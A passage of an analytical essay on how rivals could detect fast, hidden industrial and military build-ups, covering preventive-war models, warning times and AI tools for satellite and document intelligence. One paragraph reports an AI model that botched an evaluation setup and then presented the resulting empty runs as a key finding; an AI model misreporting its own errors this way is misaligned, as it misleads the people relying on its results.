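Two of these build-ups grew about as fast as an industrial explosion would, though both started very small. German aircraft output doubled about every eight months between 1933 and 1935, and so did Alabuga's between 2023 and 2026. At that rate, output doubled two to three times before outsiders could measure it. The Soviet ICBM force of the late 1960s doubled only every two years, and its silos were large and fixed, so American counts could keep up. Nobody has yet kept an accurate running count of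 anything that was growing as fast as the German and Alabuga build-ups and was indoors.

### Attacking on suspicion

A rival that expects little warning may attack before it has proof. Theories of *preventive war*, a war to stop another state from becoming stronger, usually start from a *commitment problem*, which is that the rising state cannot make a binding promise not to exploit its strength later. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that what rivals can see matters as much. Most large, rapid shifts in power come from a decision to arm rather than from economic growth alone. In their model, if rivals can see that decision perfectly, the threat of attack deters the state from arming and there is peace. If they cannot, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a *fait accompli*. Because its rivals know this, they may attack without conclusive evidence.

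The larger the shift, the less certain a rival must be before an attack is worthwhile, as a simplified example shows. Suppose state B would lose 50 points if state A armed in secret, and would lose 20 by attacking first. If B could see A arming, it would attack, so A does not arm. If B cannot see whether A is arming, an attack is worthwhile once B thinks the chance that it is arming is above 40 per cent, because 40 per cent of 50 is 20. If B stood to lose 200 points, a chance of just over 10 per cent would be enough.

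A can work this out too. If A always armed, B would always attack, but if A never armed, B would never attack and A could arm safely. Both sides therefore have reason to be unpredictable. Suppose that A loses 10 points by arming, that if B doesn't attack, A gains whatever B loses, and that an attack hurts A equally whether or not it was arming. The table shows the stable outcome, in which neither side can do better by changing its odds of arming or attacking.

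| Points at stake in the shift | Chance that A arms | Chance that B attacks | Attacks that hit an A that was not arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 0% | – |
| 50 | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| 200 | 10% | 95% | 90% |

A small shift is not worth a war, so A arms and B tolerates it. As the stakes rise, A arms less often but B attacks more often, and most of B's attacks are mistakes. The direction of this effect matters more than the attack rates themselves, which are unrealistically high because B has no evidence and A has no way to prove its innocence.

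The model suits a state secretly building its first nuclear weapon, which involves one hidden decision and one large jump in power. It suits a gradual industrial surge less well, because B can wait and look again. With yearly doubling and a six-month delay, a sector that B last saw at 2 per cent of B's own capacity has reached 2.8 per cent. Hardly any government would start a war over that when it could check again later. With three-month doubling and the same delay, a sector last seen at 25 per cent may already have reached parity, which is close to a *fait accompli*. The model therefore fits better as the delay grows relative to the doubling time, and as the hidden sector gets bigger.

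A rival would have the least warning if a country had a large civilian robot industry that it could convert to weapons within weeks. A single order would start the conversion, and the rival might not see that order even if it had counted every factory correctly.

Attacking an industry is also harder than attacking a reactor. If A's plants were scattered over hundreds of sites and B would lose 60 points by attacking instead of 20, B would not attack to prevent a shift worth 50. But B's losses from an attack would keep rising as A grew, so a government that expected to fight eventually would have a reason to fight early.

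Later models suggest that uncertainty need not lead to war. Earlier theories mostly assumed that states know how power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead assumes that they estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, as a rival counting factories would have to. The paper finds that commitment problems still cause some wars under these conditions, but fewer than the older models predict. That is reassuring only if governments revise their estimates as the evidence changes. The Air Staff in 1934 and the American missile forecasters of the 1960s did revise theirs, but they were slow to give up the assumption behind them.

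B also has options short of war. In *Hedging for Better Bets*, a declining state that is unsure of a rising state's intentions adopts limited containment. A hostile rising state then gains less by feigning cooperation, so real cooperation becomes more believable, and the declining state can refrain from war even when it expects a large shift in power. In an industrial surge, B might contain its rival by restricting sales of machine tools and building some automated plants at home. The rival might cooperate by admitting inspectors, though even a peaceful state might refuse them to protect its trade secrets.

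### What would give a rival more time

The formulas assume steady growth, but an automated economy would probably start slowly because it would have too few of the industries that make machines. If the first doubling took three years instead of one, a sector starting at 1 per cent would reach parity after 8.6 years instead of 6.6.

However, a small hidden sector might escape this slow start by buying machines from the rest of the economy, as Alabuga grew quickly by drawing on suppliers in Russia and abroad. It would run short of machine tools only once it was large enough to compete seriously for them. That would help a rival, because the sector's growth would slow at about the time its purchases became noticeable.

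Binder expects a scramble for inputs if AI becomes able to do all human work. Investors would outbid one another for machinery and construction workers, prices of physical goods would rise at first, and idle factories would reopen. Factories might even employ more people while the boom lasted. Traders would notice this within weeks. But if several countries had the same AI, the scramble would happen in all of them, and a rival could tell from high machine-tool prices that a boom was under way but not who was building weapons. It would learn more from seeing a country's orders rise while its known civilian production did not.

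The time it takes to build plants also gives a rival warning. If plants take a year to build and the sector doubles yearly, the sites now under construction will provide next year's growth. A rival that takes six months to spot them still has six months before they produce anything. Construction time is part of why American forecasts of Soviet missiles were good for a year or two ahead and poor beyond that. A sector that doubles every three months must build plants in weeks, which nearly eliminates this warning.

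### AI that reads the evidence

The delay *d* may shrink too, because AI can search images and documents faster than people can. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite images for the US government. Its deputy director told Congress that tools that detect changes, features and patterns now do about 30 per cent of its basic analytic work (Markham 2026, *National Security Space Programs*). He also said that Maven, the agency's system for finding objects in images, has more than 30,000 active users, and that military commands report it has cut the time needed to detect objects of interest by as much as 80 per cent in some cases.

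The tools would help less in finding secret factories than these figures suggest. If tools do 30 per cent of the basic work, the same staff can handle about 1.4 times as much, compared with five times as much if tools do 80 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is a best case, reported by commands that often know what kind of object they are looking for. Analysts would not have that knowledge about a new type of robot factory. The agency's then director, Frank Whitworth, said in 2025 that the threats his analysts might miss worried him more than those they knew about, and NGA wanted Maven to find anomalies as well as known objects (Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025)). Finding anomalies is harder, and neither official gave a figure for how well the software does it.

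Commercial firms are also automating the search for new construction. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that Vantor, the new name for Maxar's satellite imagery business, had a $5.3 million NGA contract to detect changes to buildings, roads and disturbed ground. Vantor is also working with Google to turn images into written reports. The two companies think this could lead to satellites that need less human direction about where to look next, according to ISS Tracker's *Vantor partners with Google AI to automate intelligence reports for government agencies*. Software that ordered its own follow-up images could provide a sharper picture of a suspicious change days or weeks sooner.

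AI may save even more time on documents. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, social media and outside databases among the ways the group finds data centres. CNN similarly found Chinese missile plants through tender notices. A language model could read every tender, job advertisement and customs record a country publishes, in any language, on the day it appears.

AI analysis of intelligence would still need checking. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models work from the research group Epoch and graded the results as they would an employee's. In October 2026 the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, and did better on well-defined tasks such as data analysis than on those that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22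 per cent of the runs produced nothing, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An AI system that made the same mistake with satellite images might report that construction had halted when cloud had blocked the view for a month.

Newer models have not met the employee standard either. Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and all fell short.

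Reading images faster shortens only part of the delay. Suppose a rival takes six months to respond: one month waiting for clear images, three months searching and checking them, and two months deciding what to do. If AI cut the searching and checking by 80 per cent, the total would fall to 3.6 months. A build-up that doubled every year would then grow 1.2-fold during the delay instead of 1.4-fold, and one that doubled every three months would grow 2.3-fold instead of fourfold. Deciding would take up most of the remaining delay. Governments could shorten it by agreeing in advance what evidence would trigger which response, though a rule that triggered an attack automatically could start a war over a false alarm.

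A state hiding a build-up will have these tools as well. *China touts AI ‘brain’ to speed up satellite targeting* (Kong, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers unveiled a system in April 2026 that uses AI agents to break an image-analysis task into steps, choose the algorithms and recover from failures without human help. The researchers have not yet explored using it on a larger scale. A government could run such a system on images of its own factories, and a language model on its own tenders and job advertisements, to find signs of the build-up before a rival did.

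The country building the factories could also try to stop satellites from photographing them. Markham told Congress that Russia and China had accelerated their investments in electronic warfare, antisatellite missiles and directed-energy weapons. Jamming or blinding satellites over an industrial region might delay a rival's count of the factories by months, but the rival would know at once where to look.
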